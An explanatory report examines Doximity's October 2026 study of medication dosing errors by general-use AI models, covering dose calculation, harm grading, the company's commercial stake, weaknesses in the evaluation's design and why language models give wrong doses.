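# Doximity's October 2026 study of medication dosing errors by AI models

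## What makes a medication dose right, and why do people ask AI for one?

Doximity is a US company that runs an online platform for medical professionals and sells AI tools to hospitals. More than 190 health systems had bought its AI suite by November 2026, according to Landi (2026) in *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems*. In late October 2026, the company released research in which general-use AI models (the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) often got medication doses wrong, according to Hughes (2026) in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*. Doximity launched a dose-checking product called DoseCheck that same autumn.

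### The parts of an order

A 40-year-old man who weighs 80 kg has a blood clot in a deep vein of the leg (deep vein thrombosis). To treat it, a doctor might order enoxaparin 80 mg by injection under the skin every 12 hours for 7 days. The drug is enoxaparin, an anticoagulant, which slows clotting. The amount is 80 and the unit is milligrams. The route is injection under the skin, the frequency is every 12 hours and the duration is 7 days. The indication, or reason for treatment, is the clot. *Medication Error Definitions* (2000), a glossary of error types, ties prescribing errors to much the same parts: patient, drug, route, frequency and dose.

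A medication order can cause harm if just one part of it is wrong. Confusing micrograms with milligrams changes a dose a thousandfold. Doctors order insulin in "units", and a handwritten U can look like a zero, so 10 units can be read as 100. A teaspoon holds about 5 mL, so a parent who measures teaspoons where the doctor meant millilitres gives about five times the intended dose. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, cites an experiment in which 84.4% of caregivers made dosing errors, and notes that US paediatricians recommend metric units only. Frequency can matter as much as amount. People with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and some patients have died after taking their weekly dose every day.

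### How the patient changes the dose

The 80 mg in the enoxaparin order comes from a rule of 1 mg per kilogram of body weight. Suppose the next patient has the same clot but is a woman of 80 who weighs 50 kg. By weight alone she needs 50 mg every 12 hours. Enoxaparin leaves the body mainly through the kidneys, though, and kidney function falls with age, so the doctor has to estimate hers. A common estimate, the Cockcroft–Gault formula, uses the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove:

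creatinine clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women

At the same creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, the man's clearance is about 93 mL/min, which is nearly normal, while the woman's is 29.5, which indicates severe kidney impairment. Below 30 mL/min, the drug label (the regulator-approved prescribing information) reduces enoxaparin to one injection a day, so she gets 50 mg a day and the man gets 160 mg. If her creatinine had been 1.1, her clearance would have been about 32 and her daily dose 100 mg.

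The reason for the adjustment is simple arithmetic. When a patient takes a drug regularly, its average level in the blood settles at

average concentration = (F × dose) ÷ (clearance × interval)

where F is the fraction of the dose that reaches the bloodstream, clearance is the rate at which the body removes the drug, and interval is the time between doses. Halve the clearance and the concentration doubles, unless the prescriber halves the dose or doubles the interval. For enoxaparin the label does the latter.

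The liver clears many other drugs. Adults usually get 50 mg a day of the antifungal caspofungin after the first dose, but only 35 mg if they have moderate liver impairment. Even in a healthy liver, a second drug can slow clearance of the first. Amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, slows the breakdown of the anticoagulant warfarin, so patients who start amiodarone commonly need a third to a half less warfarin. Age also affects the dose, because newborns have immature livers and kidneys and old people have often lost some function in both.

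The right dose also depends on why the drug is given. If the 80 kg man had no clot and needed enoxaparin only to prevent one after abdominal surgery, the usual dose would be 40 mg once a day, a quarter of his daily treatment dose. So a question such as "what is the dose of enoxaparin?" has no single right answer, and a reply that gives one number relies on unstated assumptions about the patient.

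Prescribers look these adjustments up. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Setting and Implementing Standards for Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* explains that a label typically gives a starting dose and frequency, any schedule for raising the dose, a range, a maximum, doses for specific populations and, where a drug needs it, instructions for monitoring. Treatment guidelines and hospital protocols sometimes differ from the label, so two reputable references can give different doses for the same patient.

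### Why a twofold error can kill

Every drug has a therapeutic window, the range of doses that work without serious side effects. For vitamin B12 the window is very wide. A patient who takes a 1,000-microgram tablet instead of a 100-microgram one gets ten times the intended dose, but doctors routinely prescribe 1,000 micrograms.

Drugs with a narrow therapeutic index are at the other end. The FDA explains that small differences in their dose or blood concentration can make treatment fail or cause life-threatening or disabling side effects. Warfarin is the standard example. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke or a clot in the lung, and too much causes bleeding. Patients have regular blood tests, and prescribers tend to adjust the weekly dose by 5 to 20% at a time. Taking double the intended dose for one day usually causes no harm, but repeating the error for several weeks can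 cause a fatal bleed.

*Narrow Therapeutic Index drugs* quotes a US rule under which a drug's therapeutic index counts as narrow if the median lethal dose (LD50), which kills half of those who receive it, is less than twice the median effective dose (ED50), which works in half. The ratio LD50 ÷ ED50 is one form of the therapeutic index. If a drug's index were 1.8, doubling the median effective dose would exceed the median lethal dose. Lethal doses come from animal experiments, so the ratio is a rough guide to what happens in people. Still, it explains why a count of wrong doses is a poor measure of danger unless we also know which drugs were involved and how far off the doses were.

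### Grading the harm

The index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) is a common scale for harm to actual patients. The council created it after deciding in 1996 that the field needed a standard way to categorise errors, and revised it in October 2022. Its categories run from A to I, based on whether the error reached the patient and, if so, what followed. NCC MERP (2022) defines harm broadly, as impairment of the body's structure or of physical, emotional or psychological function, and any resulting pain.

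USC (2012), a University of Southern California manual for documenting medication problems, uses the example of glyburide, a diabetes drug that lowers blood sugar, at 40 mg a day. That is twice the 20 mg maximum for standard tablets. The manual has the pharmacist record the type of problem (a dose excessive for the goals of treatment) separately from the harm because, as the table shows, the same order could lead to almost any outcome on the scale.

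| Category | Meaning | How it could look with glyburide |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | Two tablet strengths in near-identical boxes share a shelf |
| B | An error that did not reach the patient | A pharmacist spots the 40 mg order and phones the doctor |
| C | Reached the patient, no harm | The patient takes the tablets and stays well |
| D | Reached the patient, who needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or intervention to prevent it | Nurses check blood sugar overnight and it stays normal |
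| E | Temporary harm that needed intervention | Blood sugar drops and the patient needs glucose |
| F | Temporary harm with a new or longer hospital stay | The low blood sugar keeps returning and the patient is admitted |
| G | Permanent harm | Prolonged low blood sugar injures the brain |
| H | Intervention needed to sustain life | The patient stops breathing and needs a ventilator |
| I | The error may have contributed to death | The patient dies |

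Category A means no error, B to D mean error without harm, E to H mean harm, and I means death. The council treats failure to give a medication as an error that always reaches the patient, so it cannot fall under B.

The index grades outcomes, so it doesn't fit well with a test of an AI model, where no patient acts on a wrong answer. To call such an answer dangerous, evaluators have to estimate what would have happened if someone had acted on it, which depends on the drug, the patient and who might have caught the mistake. The risks of some drugs are well documented. Doshi cites roughly 100,000 emergency visits and 30,000 hospital admissions related to insulin each year in the US.

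### General-use models and clinical AI tools

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word, or piece of a word. The model answers a question by making that prediction over and over. This training teaches the model a great deal of pharmacology but doesn't give it a table of doses that it must consult, so it can get a dose wrong in several ways.

A general-use model is one that its developer offers for any purpose, such as writing code or planning a holiday. A clinical AI tool is a product for health professionals that combines a language model with medical sources, calculators or checks. OpenEvidence, a widely used American tool, finds relevant passages in a curated collection and cites them in its answer. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, calls this technique retrieval-augmented generation.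 Doximity's assistant has a built-in drug reference that Doximity (2026) describes as deterministic, meaning that it is ordinary software that always returns the same entry for the same query. In *Doximity GPT*, an earlier announcement, the company's medical director, Blau (2025), wrote that the reference had more than 3,200 drug monographs (structured entries on single drugs), which appear on screen without any AI-generated text.

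The two kinds of product overlap. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports that many hospitals are introducing chatbots for physicians that run on general-purpose models. OpenAI, which makes general-purpose models, now has products aimed at medicine. Stanford Medicine (2026) notes that it announced ChatGPT for Health, and Vera Health (2026), which sells a competing product, describes a version of ChatGPT for verified clinicians that dates from April 2026 and adds citations. The products therefore often differ in what is added to the model, such as the sources it can search and the checks on its output. When someone reports that "ChatGPT" got a dose wrong, it matters which version they used and whether it could look anything up.

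### How many physicians ask, and what about

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those who answered the question on use, 72% had brought at least one kind of AI into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. Much of this AI does paperwork, but the most common single use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the 2024 share, and 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

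More recent numbers are higher. Vaidya's *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (2026) reports that more than half of physicians in a November 2026 Doximity survey said they used AI daily, and increasingly for clinical decisions. Doximity has a commercial interest in that finding, but usage records also show growth, so there is little doubt that use is rising. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 JAMA study of clinicians who used OpenEvidence. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. That count includes nurse practitioners and physician assistants; of the 952,008 clinicians in the study, 556,200 were physicians, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). The clinicians sent about 271 million questions in total, an average of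 about two million a week.

*OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary, points out that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform. The study measured only use, so it offers no evidence on whether the answers were correct.

Doctors use AI partly because it is fast. A New York Times report in the Miami Herald describes an overnight emergency shift at Mount Sinai hospital in New York when a patient arrived with puzzling symptoms. Within seconds, two medical students and a resident were consulting OpenEvidence, which is free to them. The enoxaparin case above requires a weight, a blood result, a formula and a label, and a doctor can type all of it into a chatbot as one sentence. Doctors also turn to AI with questions outside their own field, where they are least likely to notice a wrong dose. In the JAMA study, these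 made up between 35% and 88% of physicians' questions, depending on the specialty, with the highest share in emergency medicine.

Patients also ask AI for doses. Most physicians in the AMA survey thought it helpful for patients to ask AI general questions about health and medications, but many didn't want patients to use it for tasks that need clinical judgement. Working out a dose for a particular person usually requires that judgement.

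The share of these questions that concern drugs is harder to establish. The most direct figure comes from Doximity, where Blau put it at about 30% of questions to the company's assistant in September 2025. That includes questions about interactions and side effects as well as doses. In the JAMA study, a third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management, and fewer than one in seven were about diagnosis, but treatment also includes surgery, referral and watchful waiting, so the study's figure doesn't show how many were about drugs.

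## What did Doximity report, and how much does its comparison show?

On an earnings call in November 2026, Jeff Tangney, Doximity's co-founder and chief executive, gave investors the main figures from the company's dosing study. *Doximity Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 250,000 drug-dose queries across major AI models. The answers were wrong 2.3% of the time, and 40% of the errors were serious or potentially lethal.

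This is almost certainly the research Hughes covered on 29 October, although Edgeman doesn't say so outright. Both reports describe a Doximity study of dosing errors by well-known models, and they appeared within two weeks of each other. Hughes's description of a new dose verification tool that outperformed general-use models also fits DoseCheck, which Edgeman calls a medication-safety verifier and Landi lists among the company's launches that autumn.

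Out of 1,000 dosing questions, the models would get about 23 wrong, and about 9 of those errors would be serious. A doctor who asked five such questions every working day would get a wrong dose about once every nine working days and a serious error about once a month, if the questions resembled those in the study. According to Hughes's summary, Doximity called general-use models "rife with errors". That phrase suggests a higher rate than one wrong answer in 43, but that rate is still poor for something a doctor uses as a drug reference.

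Edgeman's account omits the study's authors and place of publication, which models and versions it tested, where the questions came from, who graded the answers, and how the study defined "wrong" and "serious". It also gives no separate error rate for each model and no error rate at all for DoseCheck. Doximity may have given these details in a fuller report. Until they are available, readers can't tell how large DoseCheck's advantage is or how much of it came from the test's design.

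### Reading the 2.3%

An average across models can hide large differences between them. If four models each got 1% of doses wrong and a fifth got 7.5% wrong, the average would be 2.3%. A hospital that relied on that average would overestimate its model's error rate if it used one of the four, and greatly underestimate it if it used the fifth.

Chance is a smaller concern. If the 250,000 queries were independent, the 95% margin of error around 2.3% would be about 0.06 percentage points. But "queries" could include repeats of the same question, and a model that gets a dose wrong once will tend to get it wrong again. If the company asked 2,500 different questions 100 times each, spread across models and wordings, the margin would be up to ten times as wide, at about 0.6 points. Even then, 2.3% would be a useful estimate for those questions.

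The severity figure depends more on judgement, since no patient took the doses. A doubled warfarin dose could kill over several weeks, but a pharmacist or a blood test would probably catch the error first. Graders who assume that nobody is checking will put many more errors in the top category, "potentially lethal".

Even the overall error rate is of little use outside its own test. In August, Fierce Healthcare's *Doximity bets big on hospital adoption of enterprise AI* reported that Doximity's own assistant had a 4.8% error rate in an independent study of simulated patient cases. That is twice the rate Tangney gave for the major models in November, but the independent study counted potentially harmful errors in whole consultations, so the two figures don't show that the assistant is worse.

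### What Doximity stands to gain

By August 2026, 165 health systems had bought Doximity's AI suite. By November more than 190 had, and Edgeman reports that they included 10 of the top 20 US hospitals. Doximity promotes the suite to them as reliable. Tangney told investors in August that the hospital committees that oversee AI could face liability for its outputs and "therefore, care deeply about their accuracy", according to Fierce Healthcare. He expected hospitals to choose one tool for everyone instead of letting each doctor pick, much as companies had begun to do with AI coding assistants. If he is right, a study in which ordinary chatbots get doses wrong could help Doximity persuade hospitals to choose its suite.

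Edgeman reports that Doximity sells its AI to health systems for a nominal amount and expects to earn money from AI mainly through pharmaceutical advertising. Sixteen of the top 20 drug companies had bought advertising in its AI search product. Because advertisers pay to reach doctors, Doximity has a reason to want as many doctors as possible to use its assistant instead of ChatGPT or Claude.

Doximity introduced DoseCheck together with a partnership with Wolters Kluwer, the publisher of UpToDate, a 30-year-old clinical reference. Fierce Healthcare had listed UpToDate among Doximity's competitors in August, but by November Doximity's AI answers included UpToDate content. Announcing quarterly results on 5 November, Tangney said that with UpToDate and DoseCheck "we're extending our lead in distribution and trust", according to FinancialContent's *Doximity’s (NYSE:DOCS) Q3 CY2026 sales beat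 estimates but stock drops* (2026). Revenue had grown 3.6% in a year, to $174.5 million, and the shares fell 6.7% immediately after the release.

Doximity's assistant also competes with one from OpenEvidence. The two companies settled their lawsuits on 20 October, nine days before the dosing story. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the dispute involved claims of corporate espionage and allegations of harassment. Hughes's dosing story describes the new research as Doximity's latest attempt to stand out as the major AI companies move into healthcare.

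The result may still be right, and a company with a drug database and a large budget can run a far bigger test than most universities. But designing a test involves dozens of small decisions about questions, settings and scoring, and a company that wants a particular result can favour that result in these decisions without noticing.

### The choice of questions

Suppose a model gets 1% of ordinary adult doses wrong and 10% of doses for patients with kidney failure. The same model would have an error rate of 1.45% on a test where one question in 20 involves kidney failure, and 5.5% on a test where half of them do. The second test is useful for finding weaknesses, but its error rate doesn't measure how often a doctor's everyday questions will get wrong answers.

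The results also depend on where the questions come from. If an evaluator writes them from a drug database, a tool that uses that database is never tested on a drug missing from it. In practice, doctors misspell drug names, leave out the patient's weight and ask about drugs that are new or sold only abroad. Doximity counted more than 2,200 drug monographs in its assistant in June 2026, while Blau had given a figure of more than 3,200 in September 2025. The two figures may count different things, but either way the assistant's coverage is limited, and a fair test includes questions about drugs outside it.

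*How Doximity Ask Answers Clinical Questions*, by the company's head of clinical AI, Mullie (2026), is the most detailed account of how Doximity evaluates its AI. It dates from June, before the DoseCheck study, and covers Ask, the company's assistant, so it shows how Doximity approaches testing but doesn't establish how it ran DoseCheck. The core evaluations used nearly 2,000 scenarios on clinical reasoning, pharmacology and safety. Mullie writes that the company evaluated Ask and leading general-purpose models in the same framework and that it reports areas where Ask does less well.

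Some of the example questions resemble hard cases from practice. One concerns a 55-year-old woman who takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis and has developed what looks like pneumonia. She has been given an antibiotic and 5 mg of folic acid a day, and the question is whether the folic acid dose is right. Other questions are about drugs that don't exist, such as "blenopiravir" for hepatitis B, and test whether the model rejects the premise. A tool with a drug database has an advantage on these because a search for an invented drug finds no entry. This would help a doctor who has misremembered a name, but a test with many such questions would exaggerate how often it matters.

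A comparison of error rates also needs a rule for counting refusals. Suppose a model answers all 1,000 questions and gets 23 wrong, while a tool answers only the 700 easiest and gets 7 wrong. The tool's error rate on the questions it answered is 1%, less than half the model's 2.3%, but it gave the doctor no answer to the 300 hardest questions, where help was probably most needed. According to Mullie, Doximity measures unnecessary refusals separately when it evaluates Ask. The same count for DoseCheck would show whether it avoids errors by answering correctly or by declining to answer.

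### A product against a model

The result also depends on whether the rival models could look anything up. A programmer can query a model directly, without search or added instructions, while a doctor using a chatbot usually has web search and may have other tools. Comparing DoseCheck with models that lack search would mostly confirm that looking up a dose is better than relying on memory.

Doximity could reasonably defend such a comparison with Mullie's argument that reliability is a property of the whole system. He argues that a model with excellent reasoning still fails if it never retrieves the right guideline. In Ask, validated tools supply the doses, so the model doesn't produce them from memory. On this view, removing the drug reference to make the contest equal would be artificial, because the reference is the point of the product. By the same logic, the rivals should be tested as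 a doctor would use them, with their search, citations and medical versions switched on.

Different match-ups answer different questions, and a headline about a tool that "outperformed" general-use models could rest on a test against models with no search or on one against chatbots with search and tools on:

| Comparison | What a lower error rate for DoseCheck would show |
|---|---|
| DoseCheck against models with no search | Checking a reference beats relying on a model's memory |
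| Ask with DoseCheck against Ask without it | How much the new check adds to Doximity's own assistant |
| DoseCheck against chatbots with search and tools on | Whether a doctor gains by switching from a free chatbot |
| DoseCheck against other clinical AI tools | Which specialised product a hospital should buy |

A further complication is that a verifier checks the doses a model proposes, so it can fail either by passing a wrong dose or by flagging a right one. If a verifier stops 21 of the 23 errors in the 1,000 answers, only 2 remain. But if it also flags 5% of the 977 correct doses, it raises 49 false alarms, and 7 of every 10 warnings the doctor sees are mistaken. An evaluator who counted only the remaining errors would report a fall from 2.3% to 0.2% and miss the false alarms. A fair account of DoseCheck would give both the rate of errors that remain and the rate of correct doses flagged.

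### The answer key

A grader identifies dosing errors by comparing each dose with an answer key. If the key comes from the same reference the tool uses, the tool will score close to 100% whether or not the reference is accurate.

The problem arises wherever references disagree, as they do on enoxaparin, the anticoagulant in the earlier example. For a patient with a clot and a creatinine clearance of 12 mL/min who is not on dialysis, the US label recommends 1 mg per kilogram once a day. The European label advises against the drug when clearance is below 15 mL/min, because there is too little evidence. If a test takes its answer key from the US label, a tool that reads that label gets full marks. A model that answers that the patient should not have enoxaparin is marked wrong, perhaps seriously so, even though many European doctors would give the same answer.

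A comparison can still be useful when the tool and the answer key use the same source. If Doximity used official US labels as the key and asked about US patients, most doctors would accept the marking, and it would be odd to criticise the tool for using those labels too. The problem is greater if the key is a database that the company edits itself. Any error in that database would count against every rival that gave the correct dose, but never against Doximity's tool.

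According to Mullie, the company evaluates Ask by scoring its free-text answers against physician-validated rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain or avoid. If physicians write a rubric from several references, without seeing what the tool will look up, it provides a partly independent answer key. They could also mark a question as having more than one acceptable answer, which would deal with the enoxaparin case. But rubrics are slow to write, so writing them is feasible for 2,000 scenarios and much harder for a quarter of a million queries, unless the queries are variations on a much smaller set.

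Doximity's partnership with Wolters Kluwer makes it slightly harder to find an independent answer key for future tests. UpToDate, which Wolters Kluwer publishes, would have been an obvious choice, but Doximity's answers now draw on it, so grading them against it would be circular in the same way.

### The graders

A physician who spent one minute on each of 250,000 answers would need more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, so software probably did most of the grading, with people checking a sample. Software can be consistent and has no stake in the result, but its mistakes can greatly distort the measured error rate when true errors are rare. If a grader catches every wrong dose but also marks 1% of right doses as wrong, a reported error rate of 2.3% means a true rate of only about 1.3%. A grader that misses errors would instead make the reported rate too low. Doximity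 could resolve this by having pharmacists regrade a few hundred random answers marked right and a few hundred marked wrong, then publishing how often they disagreed with the software.

Human graders should not know which system wrote an answer. A doctor who expects a chatbot to make mistakes will look harder for them. Even with the names hidden, the citation style or layout can reveal the product, so careful evaluators put every answer into the same format first.

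Doximity has used blinding before. Mullie describes an audit in which physicians independently assessed 50 real interactions with Ask for citation fidelity, clinical accuracy, strength of evidence and communication of uncertainty. Ask averaged 4.6 out of 5. Mullie rightly calls the results preliminary and the sample limited. The average is also the wrong statistic for judging safety, because it can hide very low scores. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, Ask could have averaged 4.6 with 45 perfect scores and five scores of 1. The audit didn't include a rival product, so it can't show that Ask is better than the alternatives.

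### Running the test again

The easiest way to settle most of these doubts would be for someone else to repeat the study. They would need the questions, the answer key, the grading instructions, each model's exact version and settings, the test dates, and access to DoseCheck. The dates matter because companies update their chatbots every few weeks, so a model's results may change within months.

Academic groups often release this material. Kousar and Hu (2026) gave reviewers access to the code and data for *Can I Take Another Dose?*, which tested whether models can tell when someone may safely take more of an over-the-counter medicine. Anyone with the files can see what counted as a violation, dispute it and test a newer model. A company has more to lose from releasing its material, because its questions may come from users' private conversations, its drug database may belong partly to someone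 else, and a public test set can end up in the training data of the models it is meant to test. The company can avoid all three problems by giving the full set to an outside group under a confidentiality agreement and publishing a few hundred examples.

In June, Mullie promised a separate publication with further details of how the company evaluated Ask and what it found. Similar details about the October study would strengthen Doximity's case more than a larger sample would, because the study already covers a quarter of a million queries and the remaining doubts are about how the company chose and scored them.

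### What zero errors would prove

The fewer questions used to test a safety product, the weaker the claim that it made no dangerous errors.

If a tool makes dangerous errors at a true rate p, and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing none in n questions is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the largest error rate p that would still produce no dangerous errors in n questions 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the tool made no dangerous errors in 300 questions, its true rate could still be about 3/300, or 1%, and if the test had only 50 questions, the rate could be about 6%. One dangerous error in 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

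Tangney's figures for the major models imply that about 0.92% of all answers had a serious error, since 2.3% were wrong and 40% of those were serious. A system with that rate would answer 300 questions without a serious error about 6% of the time. So a perfect score for DoseCheck on 300 questions would not quite meet the usual standard of evidence that it was safer than the average general-use model. To show that DoseCheck was ten times safer, Doximity would need about 3,300 questions with no serious errors.

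If DoseCheck made no serious errors on the full set of 250,000 independent queries, the upper limit on its serious error rate would be about one in 83,000, far below the models' rate. The missing error rate for DoseCheck therefore matters, and it should be reported with the number of queries the tool handled, which may differ from the number the models handled.

The rule also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the questions doctors will ask, and that the graders noticed every dangerous answer. A larger sample doesn't make either assumption true. If the tool and the answer key share a mistake, grading 250,000 queries won't reveal it, and the upper limit will be falsely reassuring.

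### The earlier physician ratings

Doximity had compared its own product with other tools before the dosing study. Between 17 November 2025 and 22 January 2026, physicians completed 1,315 side-by-side evaluations of Ask, then called DoxGPT, against another tool of their choice. They typed a question from their own practice into both, chose the better clinical answer and rated how much better it was. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) reports that physicians chose DoxGPT's answer in 61% of evaluations, OpenEvidence's in 26% and ChatGPT's in 10%.

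Doximity summarises this as a win at more than twice the rate of the nearest competitor. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is uneven because DoxGPT took part in every evaluation, while OpenEvidence took part only when a physician picked it. The report doesn't give the number of evaluations for each rival. If OpenEvidence appeared in 52% of all evaluations, its 26% share would mean that it won half of its contests with DoxGPT. If it appeared in 80%, it would have won about a third. The results more firmly support the claim that DoxGPT beat whatever physicians compared it with about three times out of five.

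Most of those wins were narrow. In 67% of evaluations, physicians said the better answer was only "a bit better" or "nearly the same". They rated DoxGPT much better or far better in 24%, and the other tool in 10%. Doximity expected the answers to be similar, since the tools rely on comparable underlying models. Doximity also notes that DoxGPT performed best with certain specialists, but some of those groups were small. Among 56 cancer and blood specialists, DoxGPT won 66% of the time, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so their preference may be no stronger than that of family doctors, among whom it won 59% of the time.

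The raters could see which product they were using. They were Doximity members, and the company paid them, although it says it gave them no incentive to answer in a particular way. All were using DoxGPT for the first time, so they may have been more comfortable with the tool they knew or more interested in the new one. The company acknowledges that familiarity, the interface and payment may have influenced the ratings. It argues that the raters were broadly representative of the doctors likely to use such tools because more than 80% of US clinicians belong to Doximity, but the members who volunteered may still have differed from those who did not.

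Physicians' preferences are also weak evidence of whether the doses are correct. Their reasons for choosing DoxGPT included faster responses, easier tables and no full-screen banner advertisements, none of which makes an answer correct. They preferred it most often for drug-related questions and for complex or niche questions about evidence, and some cited its built-in drug reference. This fits the idea that looking doses up produces better answers. But a doctor who asks about an unfamiliar drug may not know the right dose, and could easily prefer an answer with a neat table and a wrong number.

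The October study counted errors, which is a better way to compare the models than the ratings were. The ratings are easier to defend in other respects. Physicians used their own questions and compared finished products as people actually use them, and the report has a page on its methods and another on its limitations. Doximity also invited people to contact its press office for specific examples or wider access to the data.

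## Why does a language model get a dose wrong?

Doximity's 2.3% figure combines errors with different causes. A model may give the wrong dose for a drug that was rarely named in its training data, but it can also start with the correct dose and multiply it by the wrong weight. Looking up the label would correct the first error but not the second.

### From question to number

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot for the dose of enoxaparin to treat a leg clot in an 82-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.8 mg/dL. The chatbot has no search or calculator switched on, so it answers from what it learned in training.

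The software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words, numbers or pieces of them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. The model then calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. After "enoxaparin 60 mg every", the model might give "12" a probability of 70% and "24" a probability of 25%. The model produces the dose the same way as the words around it, as a likely continuation of the text.

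The software usually picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. With the numbers above, about one doctor in four would see "24". *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect between July and September 2025. The researchers gave free versions of six chatbots three difficult cases, all about antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys, and repeated each prompt three times in fresh browser sessions. The daily dose varied by an average of 469% for ChatGPT, which means the highest answer was nearly six times the lowest, too wide a range to prescribe from. For OpenEvidence, which looks up medical literature, the average was 50%. Only one person ran the repeats for each chatbot, so the ranking is uncertain.

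It also matters whether the model writes out its working. If it starts with the dose, it has to account for the woman's age, weight, sex and creatinine while predicting only a few tokens. If it works out her kidney function first, the result becomes part of the text and makes the dose much easier to predict. Hambrick and colleagues argue that language models don't use equations to solve dosing problems and only infer plausible answers from patterns in text. This is a fair description of a model that answers straight away, but it is too strong for models that write out their working, and some chatbots in the study applied suitable equations.

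### The enoxaparin dose, worked through

The Cockcroft–Gault formula gives the woman's creatinine clearance as

(140 − 82) × 60 ÷ (72 × 1.8) × 0.85 ≈ 23 mL/min

Her creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. At that level, the current US label, Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection, for subcutaneous and intravenous use* (2026), reduces the usual 1 mg/kg every 12 hours to 1 mg/kg once a day, so she should get 60 mg a day. A model that doesn't adjust for her creatinine would recommend 60 mg every 12 hours, or 120 mg a day, which is double the right dose of a drug whose main danger is bleeding.

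The same label contains several other doses that a model could give her by mistake:

| What the model does | Order | Daily total |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the label correctly | 60 mg once a day | 60 mg |
| Ignores the creatinine | 60 mg every 12 hours | 120 mg |
| Uses the once-daily hospital dose for patients without severe kidney impairment (1.5 mg/kg) | 90 mg once a day | 90 mg |
| Uses the dose for people of 75 and over with a major heart attack (0.75 mg/kg) | 45 mg every 12 hours | 90 mg |
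| Uses the dose that prevents clots in severe kidney impairment | 30 mg once a day | 30 mg |

Each of these doses is right for some patient, which makes the mistakes hard to spot. The heart-attack dose is an especially easy mistake because she is 82 and the label lowers that dose for older patients. For other uses, the label doesn't reduce the dose for age unless the kidneys are impaired.

Some calculation errors would not change her dose. A model that omits the factor of 0.85 for women gets a clearance of 27 mL/min and still reaches the right dose. If her creatinine were 1.5, the same error would raise her estimated clearance from 27 to 32 mL/min and double her dose. An evaluator who checked only the final dose in the original case would miss the error.

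### Facts the model barely learned

Models seldom get a fact wrong when it appears often in their training data. Many guidelines and textbooks give enoxaparin's standard dose, but far less is written about many other drugs. The research institute Ai2 tested its own model, Olmo 3, whose training data anyone can inspect. According to Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), the model showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51–59% of the drugs tested. For another 12–18%, it seemed to rely on parts of the name, such as the ending.

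The ending of a drug's name can identify its class but not its dose. Lisinopril and ramipril are both ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure, but a common adult starting dose is 10 mg for lisinopril and 2.5 mg for ramipril. Olmo 3 is much smaller than the leading commercial models, which probably contain information about more drugs, so Ai2's percentages don't apply to them. Those models probably also rely on name endings, at least for drugs about which they contain little information.

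*A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, which used questions from China's pharmacist licensing exam, found that several models invented drug names, doses or side effects when questions were obscure. A model can also give the right amount of a drug but the wrong instructions for taking it. In *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, ChatGPT said that patients could take the HIV drug ainovirine with or without food, when they must take it on an empty stomach.

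A model may also have learned an outdated dose. The safety notice *Lovenox (enoxaparin sodium injection)* reports that the FDA and the manufacturer revised the drug's label in 2004 to describe the dose adjustment for severe kidney impairment. Anyone who followed an older text without that adjustment would give the 82-year-old twice the current dose. Training data can include both versions, and a model cannot reliably identify the current one.

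For enoxaparin, two decades of newer writing probably outweigh the older writing. Recent changes are a bigger problem, because a model can't have learned a dose that regulators approved after its training ended. Hartman, a vice president at Wolters Kluwer, argues in Medical Economics' *Why ‘off-the-shelf’ general-purpose LLMs aren’t fit for medication use cases* (2026) that guidance from six months ago may no longer apply. His company sells clinical reference products, so he has a reason to stress this, but doctors have long had the same problem with printed handbooks.

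### Right numbers in the wrong place

A model can have learned every number in a drug's label and still combine them wrongly. For patients treated in hospital for a clot, the enoxaparin label allows either 1 mg/kg every 12 hours or 1.5 mg/kg once a day. A model that combines the second amount with the first frequency would recommend 1.5 mg/kg every 12 hours, and an 80 kg man would get 240 mg a day instead of 160 or 120. A model can also mix up doses for different indications, for example by recommending for a patient with a clot the 40 mg a day used to prevent clots after abdominal surgery.

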